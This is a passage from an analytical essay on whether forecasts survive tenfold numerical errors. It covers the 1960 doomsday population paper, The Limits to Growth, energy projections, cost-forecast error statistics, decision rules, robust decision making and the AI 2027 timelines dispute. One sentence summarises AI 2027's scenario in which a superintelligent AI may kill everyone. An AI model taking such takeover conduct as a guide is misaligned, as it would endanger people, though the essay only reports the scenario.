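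The world's birth rate has fallen to slightly under half its 1960 level as contraception has become easier to get, more women have studied and taken jobs, and families have moved to cities. Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook the conditions of one period for permanent ones. He notes that someone in 200 BCE who extended the growth that followed the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

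By late 2024 the 1960 study's population curve was ten times too high, and on 13 November 2026 it gave no meaningful number. Cuthbertson (2026), in *A 1960 study predicted the world will end today*, noted that day that the United Nations expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084, and that some economists now worry more about too few births than too many.

#### What the three meant by it

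Some readers think nobody was supposed to believe the date, which was also von Foerster's birthday. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). On this account, the paper was meant to show that population growth could not go on as before and that people should limit it before a finite planet did. The paper does propose a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold the population steady by cutting births to about half. But von Foerster and his co-authors also defended their mathematics vigorously when other scientists called it ridiculous, and Time described him in 1960 as arguing with "earnest and scholarly equations".

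Rocha's reading changes which conclusion to test. The paper was right that growth had to slow. Births did halve, though mostly because people wanted smaller families and not because any government ran a peoplo-stat. The paper was wrong that the existing pattern led to 2026, and people with other purposes used that claim. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry cited the paper to a Canadian parliamentary committee as an argument for pesticides.

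The precedent is a problem for forecasts of explosive growth that rely on the long acceleration of the past. For most of history, the best evidence about output is population, and the earlier forecast closely fit two thousand years of population data. Hanson avoids part of the problem by assuming eras of steady growth separated by sudden changes, instead of one accelerating curve. But he has to assume that the conditions that produced the earlier changes still hold.

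### Resources that should have run out

The best-known forecast of exhaustion is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), written by Donella Meadows and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and sponsored by the Club of Rome, an international association of officials, businesspeople and scientists. It concluded that the planet probably could not support growth at the rates of the time much beyond 2100, if that long, even with advanced technology.

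#### Five times the reserves

Part of the argument was a table of how long various resources would last. Dividing known reserves by yearly use gives the number of years they would last if use never changed. If use grows by a fraction r each year, a reserve that would have lasted s years at constant use lasts

T = ln(rs + 1) / r

Known petroleum reserves in 1972 were enough for 31 years at constant use. Use was expected to grow by 3.9% a year, so rs is 1.21 and the formula gives 20 years. *The Limits to Growth* repeated the calculation assuming the true amount was five times the known reserves. The last column below shows the result for a tenfold error.

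| Resource | Growth in use a year | Years left at constant use | Years left with growing use | With five times the reserves | With ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 4.1% | 11 | 9 | 29 | 42 |
| Petroleum | 3.9% | 31 | 20 | 50 | 66 |
| Lead | 2.0% | 26 | 21 | 64 | 91 |
| Iron | 1.8% | 240 | 93 | 173 | 211 |
| Chromium | 2.6% | 420 | 95 | 154 | 181 |

This argument applies Kurzweil's defence to scarcity. If consumption grows exponentially, ten times as much chromium lasts less than twice as long. The arithmetic is correct, and it makes the conclusion look nearly unaffected by errors in the data.

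By the 1972 calculations, gold should have run out in 1981, or in 2001 with five times the reserves. Petroleum should have run out in 1992, or in 2022 with five times the reserves. Mines now produce more gold than they did in 1972, and the world burns about twice as much oil.

The forecast overestimated the growth rate. Use doubled in a little over fifty years, which is growth of about 1.3% a year, a third of the expected rate. At that pace, five times the 1972 reserves would last 85 years instead of 50. The forecast also treated reserves as a fixed stock, even when it multiplied them by five. Reserves are the deposits that companies have already found and can extract at a profit, so they grow when prices rise, when geologists explore, and when engineers learn to use poorer ores.

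#### A collapse that survived every change of number

*The Limits to Growth* centered on a computer model that linked population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. The modelers defended it much as other forecasters dismiss a tenfold error. They wrote that its graphs were "not exact predictions". Someone who throws a ball into the air knows that it will slow down, turn and fall, without being able to calculate exactly how high it will go. They wanted the same kind of knowledge about whether the world economy would settle at its limits or overshoot and crash.

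In the standard run of the model in *The Limits to Growth*, industry grew until resources became scarce, and then output and population fell. When the team doubled the resources available in 1900, industry grew larger, and its pollution caused the collapse by cutting food production and raising the death rate. In another run, they held the population constant after 1975, and the book describes a "sudden collapse of the industrial system" when resources gave out. They reported that a forecast of growth followed by collapse was justified under every assumption they had tested.

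Their confidence was reasonable so far as the numbers went. But each run kept the same equations, and the critics' complaint was about those.

#### The replies of Nordhaus and the Sussex group

The economist William Nordhaus criticised the approach in 1973 and again in 1992. *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus 1992) set out a simpler model to show what the result depended on. In this model, output depends on labour, natural resources, land, capital and the level of technology, and the first four have shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Land is fixed, capital grows at the same rate as output, and people use the same small fraction of the remaining resources each year, so the amount used falls steadily.

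Let h be the yearly improvement in technology, n population growth and μ the fraction of resources used each year. Output then grows at

g = h + 0.6n − 0.1μ + 0.2g

Solving for g and subtracting n gives the growth of output per person:

(h − 0.2n − 0.1μ) / 0.8

The last two terms are the drag from crowding and depletion. If population grows by 1% a year and people use 1% of the remaining resources each year, the drag is 0.3 points. If technology never improves, output per person then falls by almost 0.4% a year forever, and the forecast of decline is right. If technology improves by 1% a year, output per person rises by almost 0.9% a year. A larger initial stock of resources would not change either growth rate, because the size of the stock does not appear in the formula.

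The threshold was technical progress of about 0.3% a year, and the main equations of the *Limits* model allowed for no continuing improvement. Its functions for farm yields and for resources used per unit of output did not change over time. For the 1992 version, the team adjusted the two functions once to match what had happened since 1972, then held them fixed again.

Nordhaus's optimism also has a limited margin for error. If technology improved by 0.1% a year instead of 1%, his formula implies that living standards would fall by a quarter of a per cent a year. He noted that the drag on growth increases if people cannot easily substitute other inputs for the slowest-growing one, such as land in an economy run by machines.

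A group at the University of Sussex had tested the same point on the original model. In *Models of Doom* (1973), H. S. D. Cole, Christopher Freeman and their colleagues added steady improvements of one or two per cent a year in finding resources, recycling them and controlling pollution, and the model no longer collapsed. *Limits to the Growth Debate*, published in Resources four years after *The Limits to Growth* came out, praised the Sussex study and faulted the *Limits* team for neglecting prices. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people then use less of it, look for more and invent replacements, but the model did not include this response.

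According to a defense of the book in Resilience, economists' training leads them to see change as smooth and gradual, whereas real systems can crash. This is a fair criticism of Nordhaus's formula, which cannot produce a crash whatever numbers he puts into it, but it does not show that the *Limits* model contained the right mechanism for one.

#### How the conclusion stands

*The Limits to Growth* claimed that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if the trends of 1972 continued, so nobody can settle the claim before 2072. Those trends have also changed, since the population growth rate has more than halved.

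The 1992 version can be tested sooner. In its basic scenario, food production per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades. Industrial production per person peaks around 2010 and then falls by about 4% a year, which would have roughly halved it by now. In reality, both have risen. The scenario also has population peaking around 2035 and falling by more than half by 2100, whereas the United Nations expects a peak about fifty years later and only a slight fall afterwards.

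The same book also contains an arithmetical error of more than tenfold. It proposed that the world settle at an industrial output of $350 per person, which it described as South Korea's level and enough for the comforts of Western Europe. Nordhaus pointed out that income per person in the rich countries was about $20,170, or 58 times as much. Dennis Meadows, a co-author, replied that the figure meant consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus converted it and found it still too low by a factor of 11.

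This error did invalidate the conclusion it supported. The proposal was attractive because growth could stop and people could still live like Europeans, but at the stated income they would have lived, by Nordhaus's comparison, like the people of Somalia or Chad. The argument that resources are limited did not depend on the $350 figure, so the error did not weaken it.

### Nuclear and solar power

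In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He gave no figure, but the phrase implies a price so low that reading the meters would cost more than the payments collected. No country with nuclear power stations has come near that price.

Optimists were right that a little uranium produces a great deal of heat, but fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. Most of the rest is the cost of building the plant. If fuel accounts for a fifth of the total, making it free lowers the total by only a fifth, and people must still pay for the cables that bring the power to their homes. Bottlenecks limit the gains from automation in the same way. The forecast of very cheap electricity would have failed whether the estimate of fuel costs was exactly right or ten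 times too high.

In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have about 4,450 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The actual figure was about 350, so the forecast was almost thirteen times too high. Construction costs rose, growth in electricity demand slowed, and accidents in 1979 and 1986 turned many voters against the technology. The forecast that nuclear power could dominate a country's electricity supply came true in France, which still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, but nuclear power never dominated the world's supply as forecast.

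Solar power, by contrast, grew much faster than forecast. The International Energy Agency, which advises mainly rich countries on energy policy, projected in its 2010 *World Energy Outlook* that the world would have about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2024. The world passed that amount around the beginning of 2015, and by the end of 2024 it had about 1,900 gigawatts, more than ten times the projection.

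Capacity was about 40 gigawatts at the end of 2010. Reaching the forecast 180 by 2024 would have taken 2.2 doublings, or one every six and a half years. Reaching the actual 1,900 took 5.6, or one every two and a half years. The agency knew the starting level well but got the rate wrong, and it kept making the same kind of mistake for years, projecting flat yearly installations while real installations climbed. It describes these scenarios as the results of governments' stated policies, not predictions, but many people planned as if they were predictions.

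Anyone who concluded from the projection that solar power would remain marginal was wrong. Solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and a tenth of that would have been negligible. A forecaster who had predicted a large role for solar because its costs were falling would have been right. Choosing cautious numbers did not prevent the error, because cautious forecasters had not considered that their numbers might be too low.

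### How far cost forecasts usually miss

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond measured forecast errors using cost records for 53 technologies. From each past date, they extended the trend of the preceding years and compared the result with what happened next.

They treated the cost of a technology as falling by a constant percentage a year on average, with a random surprise added each year. The surprises accumulate, and the forecaster also has to estimate the trend from a limited record. If the surprises are independent, the typical error in a forecast n years ahead, measured as a logarithm, is

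s × √(n + n²/m)

where s is the size of a typical yearly surprise and m is the number of years of data. The first term under the root comes from the surprises still to come. The second comes from having the growth rate slightly wrong, and it becomes the larger of the two once the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back.

Suppose the typical surprise is 15% and the record covers thirty years.

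| Years ahead | Typical error | Chance of a tenfold error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 times | almost none |
| 10 | 1.7 times | less than 0.01% |
| 20 | 2.4 times | about 1% |
| 40 | 4.3 times | about 11% |

These figures are somewhat too favourable. Farmer and Lafond found that good and bad years tend to come in runs, which makes forecast errors larger than they would be if each year were independent. Once they allowed for this, the errors for very different technologies followed the same distribution. They applied the method to solar panels and expected costs to keep falling by about 10% a year, but costs have since fallen faster.

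The table shows how often a sound method misses tenfold, which the Bayesian calculation had to assume. When a cost trend is extended by ten years, this almost never happens, so a miss of that size would be close to proof that the trend had broken. At forty years it happens about once in nine tries, so it is much weaker evidence of a break. But the table covers only the costs of technologies that stayed in production long enough to leave a record. Capacity depends on governments and voters as well as engineers, and the errors in the solar and nuclear projections were much larger. No comparable record exists for the growth of an economy run by machines.

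### Remembered cases and counted ones

These forecasts are not a random sample. People remember the 1940 memorandum because governments built the bomb, and the population paper because its date was ridiculous. Suppose a hundred forecasts contained tenfold errors, and the conclusions of ten survived. If historians wrote about all ten but only nine of the ninety failures, a reader would conclude that such forecasts survive more than half the time, when the true rate was one in ten. If historians preferred comic failures, readers would underestimate the survival rate instead.

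Nordhaus, who had criticised the *Limits* team for twenty years, warned that earlier false alarms did not mean there was no danger. He thought pollution might set limits that scarce minerals had not, because market prices do not reflect the damage it causes.

Few researchers have scored long-range forecasts systematically. Muehlhauser looked for evidence in 2019 and found very little he could use, because most old forecasts were too vague to mark right or wrong, or came without probabilities. In one of the better exercises, Richard Albright asked a panel in 2002 to judge a hundred technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Fewer than half had come about on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Costs in those fields had fallen steadily for decades, which fits Farmer and Lafond's finding that such trends are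 comparatively safe to extend.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) evaluated forecasts that specialists in world politics made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. The specialists were better than educated generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change.

None of these studies recorded both the size of each forecast's numerical error and whether its conclusion survived. The historical cases show that a conclusion can survive or fail, and how, but they are not enough to estimate how likely the next forecaster is to be right in saying that a factor of ten makes no difference.

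## Which decisions depend on the size of the number

Nobody knows how often a conclusion survives a tenfold error, but people who act on forecasts often need to know only whether the error would change what they should do. A badly wrong forecast can still lead to the right choice, but people can also act too late on a forecast whose conclusion survives the error.

### When a tenfold error changes the choice

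Suppose preparing for a change costs C and avoids an expected loss of B, where B is the chance of the change multiplied by the damage that preparation would prevent. Preparing is worthwhile if B is larger than C. B is the estimate, C is the threshold, and B/C is the margin.

If B is ten times too high, the true figure is B/10, and preparing is still worthwhile if B/10 is more than C. The error therefore changes the choice only when B/C is between 1 and 10. The table assumes that preparing costs $10 million.

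| Estimated loss avoided | B/C | Choice on the estimate | Choice if the estimate is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.5 | Don't prepare | Don't prepare |
| $40 million | 4 | Prepare | Don't prepare |
| $300 million | 30 | Prepare | Prepare |

If the estimate is ten times too low, correcting it changes the choice when B/C lies between 0.1 and 1. Failing to prepare because of a tenfold underestimate can cost up to nine times C, or $90 million here, while preparing because of a tenfold overestimate wastes at most nine-tenths of C, or $9 million.

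If the true figure is equally likely to be a tenth of the estimate or ten times it, its average is about five times the estimate, and preparing is worthwhile once B/C exceeds 0.2. But some estimates cannot be ten times too low. If a forecaster puts the chance of the change at 30%, the true chance can be at most about 3.3 times as high.

### Lead time

A measure must also be ready before the change arrives. If it takes L years to prepare and the change comes in T years, it will be too late to help when L is larger than T. Otherwise people can wait up to T − L years before starting.

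| Time the measure takes | Change comes in 2 years | Change comes in 7 years | Change comes in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Can wait 1 year | Can wait 6 years | Can wait 19 years |
| 5 years | Too late | Can wait 2 years | Can wait 15 years |
| 10 years | Too late | Too late | Can wait 10 years |

A tenfold error in METR's forecast delays the predicted change by two years, which hardly matters to someone preparing for one twenty years away. But if the change was expected in four years and a measure to prepare for it takes five, the delay leaves enough time to finish the measure, provided it starts within a year.

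Errors in growth rates can do more harm. Suppose a government that read Cotra's report in 2020 was considering a fifteen-year programme to train specialists in AI safety. If AI was due around 2053, the government could have waited until 2038 to begin, but if AI was due in 2030, even a programme begun in 2020 would have finished five years too late. Cotra's conclusion that AI would probably arrive this century may well prove right, but it would not have helped with this decision.

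### The dispute over AI 2027

The fullest argument about whether to act on uncertain dates concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and automates the economy within a year or two. Whether the AI then kills everyone depends on what governments do. Its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

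A model supported the date by estimating when a "superhuman coder" would exist, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal went through the model's code and criticized its structure and presentation.

#### A curve that ignores its starting point

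The simpler of the model's two methods starts from METR's 80% time horizon. This was 15 minutes in early 2025, and the model had it doubling every 4.5 months at first. In one version the pace stayed constant. In another, to which the authors gave a probability of 40 to 45%, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take only

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

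The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it starts. titotal pointed out that even if it started at a nanosecond and the job required tasks a trillion years long, the curve would still predict superhuman coders before the end of 2029.

On an accelerating curve, an error in the starting time horizon has little effect on the forecast. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of a month and a half, or about 250 working hours, which is ten doublings from 15 minutes. Those doublings take 29 months on the accelerating curve. If the true starting point is ten times lower, reaching the same horizon takes 34 months, a delay of five months, compared with fifteen if the doubling time were constant. Even a billionfold error would delay the predicted date by only fifteen months, so the forecast depends very little on its data.

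Lifland replied that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting point should also assume slower doublings at first, which moves the whole curve to a later date. If the curve is extended backwards by the same rule, a tenfold error delays it by about nineteen months. This correction is reasonable, but it removes most of the forecast's apparent immunity to such an error.

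titotal's other criticisms included these:

- The authors gave no reason for choosing 10% and, in the original version, did not allow for uncertainty about it.
- Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's data about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months.
- For the more complicated method, the authors drew a curve through scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but the simulation used dates that they had chosen by judgement.
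- A graph that the authors shared widely as their prediction did not come from the model.

titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit the record, if one accepts plausible excuses for ignoring some of the data. They put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to ten years away, or never.

#### What the authors conceded

The authors' fullest answer is the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The most important error it admits concerned how much AI speeds up research. The model assumed that AI already made progress 1.1 times as fast and would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time superhuman coders arrived. Halfway there, the code used the geometric mean of the two, 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the gain above 1, which gives

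1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

titotal had noticed the problem by running the model backwards. It gave a factor of about 0.6 for 2022, as if AI tools had once slowed researchers down.

Correcting this error made the median date nine months later. The combined corrections, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500 and apologised for the graph.

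The authors kept the accelerating curve and now think they gave it too little weight. An AI that is better than people at everything could complete any task people can, however long the task takes them, so its time horizon would have no limit. It could reach that point with finite computing power only if later doublings came more easily than earlier ones. titotal rejects the premise of this argument, because a person with an enormous amount of time could also accomplish a great deal.

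The authors could fairly say that their main claim survived, since a 30% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 is still serious. But the correction would have changed some people's plans. A three-year measure begun in April 2025 would have finished in April 2028, eight months after the original median date but nineteen months before the corrected one. The correction would not have mattered for a one-year measure, which would have finished before both dates, or for a ten-year measure, which would have finished after both.

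#### Whether to start law school

titotal's main objection was that people were making life decisions because of a "shoddy" model. titotal advised them to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, and to avoid actions that would go badly wrong if the forecast did.

Lifland answered that people can't avoid decisions that depend on when powerful AI arrives. Law school costs a lot up front and pays off over a whole career, so it makes less sense if powerful AI is close. People who ignore AI as too speculative are in effect assuming that it is far away, while those who avoid costly commitments because the future is uncertain are assuming that it may be near. Lifland thought it better to state a probability, even a rough one.

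The cost rule shows which students need a good estimate. Suppose a law degree costs $200,000 in fees and lost wages, and adds nothing to a graduate's earnings if AI takes over legal work first. If it would otherwise add $800,000, the degree is worth taking unless the chance of a takeover exceeds 75%, so the student should enrol whether that chance is 10%, 30% or 55%. If the degree would add only $300,000, the student should enrol at 30% but not at 55%. A correction as large as the one to the AI 2027 model would change the second student's choice but not the first's.

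*The practical value of flawed models*, another reply to titotal, by someone who works on AI governance, accepts most of the technical criticism but argues that inaction is also a bet and that robust plans may not exist in some fields. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years might go straight into state-level policy or work with the current administration, while someone who expects it in thirty would do better to build expertise first. A compromise between the two might work poorly in either case.

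### The latest forecast from the same group

The group's dates have since moved in both directions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the criticised model with its *AI Futures Model*, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues returned to 2027 as the year when a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define that arrival as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo the top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

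Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as AI has historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

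They wrote that mistakes in their modelling were "very unlikely" to undermine the high-level conclusions. They have some grounds for this, because they used several methods, whose central dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028. But these methods rely heavily on evidence about one company, so an error in that evidence would move several of the dates together.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises an objection that a better measurement of Anthropic's speed would not answer. METR's evidence is about the automation of AI research. Whether automated researchers could quickly build an AI that outperforms experts in every other field may depend on how fast data can be collected in those fields, which METR did not study. The evidence therefore supports the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher much better than the forecast of an AI that beats experts everywhere.

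Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or slow their most advanced work, and governments then to reach an international agreement. Under the lead-time rule, if that agreement takes three years to negotiate, it comes too late for a change in 2027, and only measures that take months can help. If the change comes in 2032, governments have time to negotiate the agreement.

### Plans that do tolerably well in many futures

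A plan that suited only one of this group's dates would have needed rewriting twice in under two years. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when 2027 passes without the dramatic change. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, had turned this idea into a method called robust decision making more than twenty years earlier. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) developed it for "deep uncertainty", in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely different outcomes are, or which outcomes are better. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the method's purpose as using computation to make better decisions instead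 of better predictions.

Analysts using the method simulate hundreds to millions of possible futures and test each candidate plan in all of them. They look for a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across the whole range, even if it isn't the best in any one future. One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much more a plan costs in a given future than the best plan for that future.

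Suppose a town doesn't know whether flooding will cause $5 million, $50 million or $500 million of damage. A high wall costs $60 million and stops any flood. A low wall costs $20 million and is enough for the two smaller cases, and the town can raise it for another $50 million if river measurements show that a higher wall is needed.

| Damage without a wall | Regret: no wall | Regret: high wall | Regret: low wall, raised if needed |
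|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0 | $55 million | $15 million |
| $50 million | $30 million | $40 million | 0 |
| $500 million | $440 million | 0 | $10 million |
| Largest regret | $440 million | $55 million | $15 million |

In each of the three cases, the low wall costs the town at most $15 million more than the best choice, even though the possible damage varies a hundredfold and nobody has assigned probabilities to the cases. This plan works only if the measurements arrive early enough for builders to raise the wall before the flood, so the lead-time rule still applies.

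#### Sustainable development

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method by asking how the world can grow richer during the 21st century without ruining the environment. They asked other RAND experts to stand in for the opposing sides of the debate, and sorted what they learned into four parts: actions governments could take soon, uncertainties outside governments' control, possible relationships between causes and effects, and standards for judging the outcome. The uncertainties included how fast the world economy would grow and how quickly that growth would become less damaging to the environment. The standards differed in how much weight they gave to the environment and to different parts of the world.

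Popper, Lempert and Bankes began with strategies that set the pace of environmental effort in advance, called Stay the Course, Slight Speed-Up and Crash Effort, and found that no fixed strategy was robust. They then tried strategies that aim for an environmental milestone, and finally one they called Safety Valve. In *Shaping the Future* (2005), they explain that such a valve in climate policy is meant to ensure that emissions fall without the cuts becoming too expensive.

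The team identified Safety Valve as a robust strategy, then searched for the futures in which it did worst and compared it with the best alternative in those futures. They also tested it in futures chosen to be surprising. They still found futures in which another strategy would have done better, and described these as a risk that Safety Valve could not remove.

The sensible plan in this case was to adjust as evidence came in. A plan that people can correct later can work with a less accurate forecast. This partly answers the complaint that no robust plan exists for AI policy, but only for policies that people can adjust faster than AI changes.

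The method can test a plan only against futures that somebody has put into the computer. Lempert and colleagues named *The Limits to Growth* among the failed predictions that had put people off long-range analysis. Its runs all shared the same equations, whereas robust decision making asks analysts to vary the relationships in a model as well as the numbers.

### Rankings and magnitudes in a model of automation

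Wossnig (2026) sorts the results of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* by how far readers should trust them. He simulates households, companies, a government and foreign owners while machines take over more of the work. His aim is to find which tax could reach the lasting profits from AI, especially in a country such as Britain, where foreign companies own the AI and collect licence fees for it.

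In Wossnig's model, taxes on robots, corporate profits or AI usage mostly miss the profits of foreign companies. A levy where those companies earn the money, such as a digital services tax, does reach those profits.

| Group | Findings |
|---|---|
| Robust | Which tax reaches the profits, and why; that taxing domestic AI companies may drive business abroad, which matters far more in the country that hosts them; that untaxed profits reinvested by foreign owners transfer ownership of the economy to them |
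| Fragile | Every magnitude, including AI profits of an eighth of output, foreign ownership of about 70% of capital, and unemployment of 10 to 20% |
| Outside the model | Whether governments can enforce the tax, recessions, how fast AI improves and how far it spreads, and people's welfare |

The robust findings depend on whether a mechanism exists and the direction of its effect. If foreign owners reinvest their profits in Britain, they end up owning more of the country, whether the profits are large or small. Wossnig therefore advises using the model to rank policies and reporting its figures only as ranges.

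A government can use a ranking to choose how to tax these profits, but not to decide whether the tax is worth having. If the profits are a tenth of the assumed size, they make up 1.25% of output instead of 12.5%. The levy is still the best of the taxes considered, but whether to impose it depends on whether the revenue, which can be at most 1.25% of output, outweighs the cost of collection, lost investment and retaliation by the owners' home country.

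Some of the robust findings also hold only under certain conditions. If foreign owners take all their profits home instead of reinvesting them, foreign ownership does not grow. The paper calls an eighth of output a conservative assumption because AI companies may gain pricing power, but notes that the leading developers lose money today and that competition could erode profits. Like the *Limits* team, Wossnig mostly tested his findings by changing numbers and adding features within one framework. He accepts that AI might change the structure of the economy, which he calls the deepest limitation of his approach.

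### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

The claim that a conclusion would hold "even at a tenth" can also keep a forecast from ever being proved wrong. For example, if AI doesn't complete month-long software tasks by the end of 2028, as forecast, the forecaster can say that the starting figure was ten times too high and move the date to late 2030. If that forecast fails too, the forecaster can claim a hundredfold error and move the date to late 2032, and so on indefinitely.

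The remedy is for the forecaster to state beforehand what observation, by what date, would make them give up the conclusion. METR's chart alone can't provide this test, because its trend line would be just as straight if every value were off by the same factor, so the test has to come from real work. For example, to allow for one tenfold error and no more, the forecaster might agree to abandon the forecast if, at the end of 2030, AI agents at the leading companies still fail more than half of the month-long software projects that engineers give them.

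Naam made this kind of comparison between the AI 2027 curve and records of work at OpenAI and Google. But he chose it after the forecast was made, and the forecasters had not agreed that it would count against them, so they can still argue that it measures something else.

The AI Futures Project gives a related reason for publishing detailed models, which is that people can check the models' predictions about time horizons and the pace of research before the final event. The group changed its dates when METR's estimate contradicted its August forecast. Its new forecast will be harder to judge, because a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts before 2028 is compatible with either outcome, and the forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group could make the 2027 forecast easier to test by saying now how large a slowdown would excuse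 a miss.

A sceptic's view can also survive a tenfold error. Acemoglu's estimate implies that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If AI added ten times as much, a sceptic could still call 0.7 points modest. Sceptics should therefore also name a figure that would change their minds, such as three consecutive years of American productivity growth above 4%.

A test can inform a decision about preparing only if its result arrives before preparation has to start. If powerful AI may arrive in 2030 and a precaution takes two years to put in place, people need the result by 2028. A test that finishes at the end of 2030 would show who was right, but anyone who had waited for the result would have started preparing too late.
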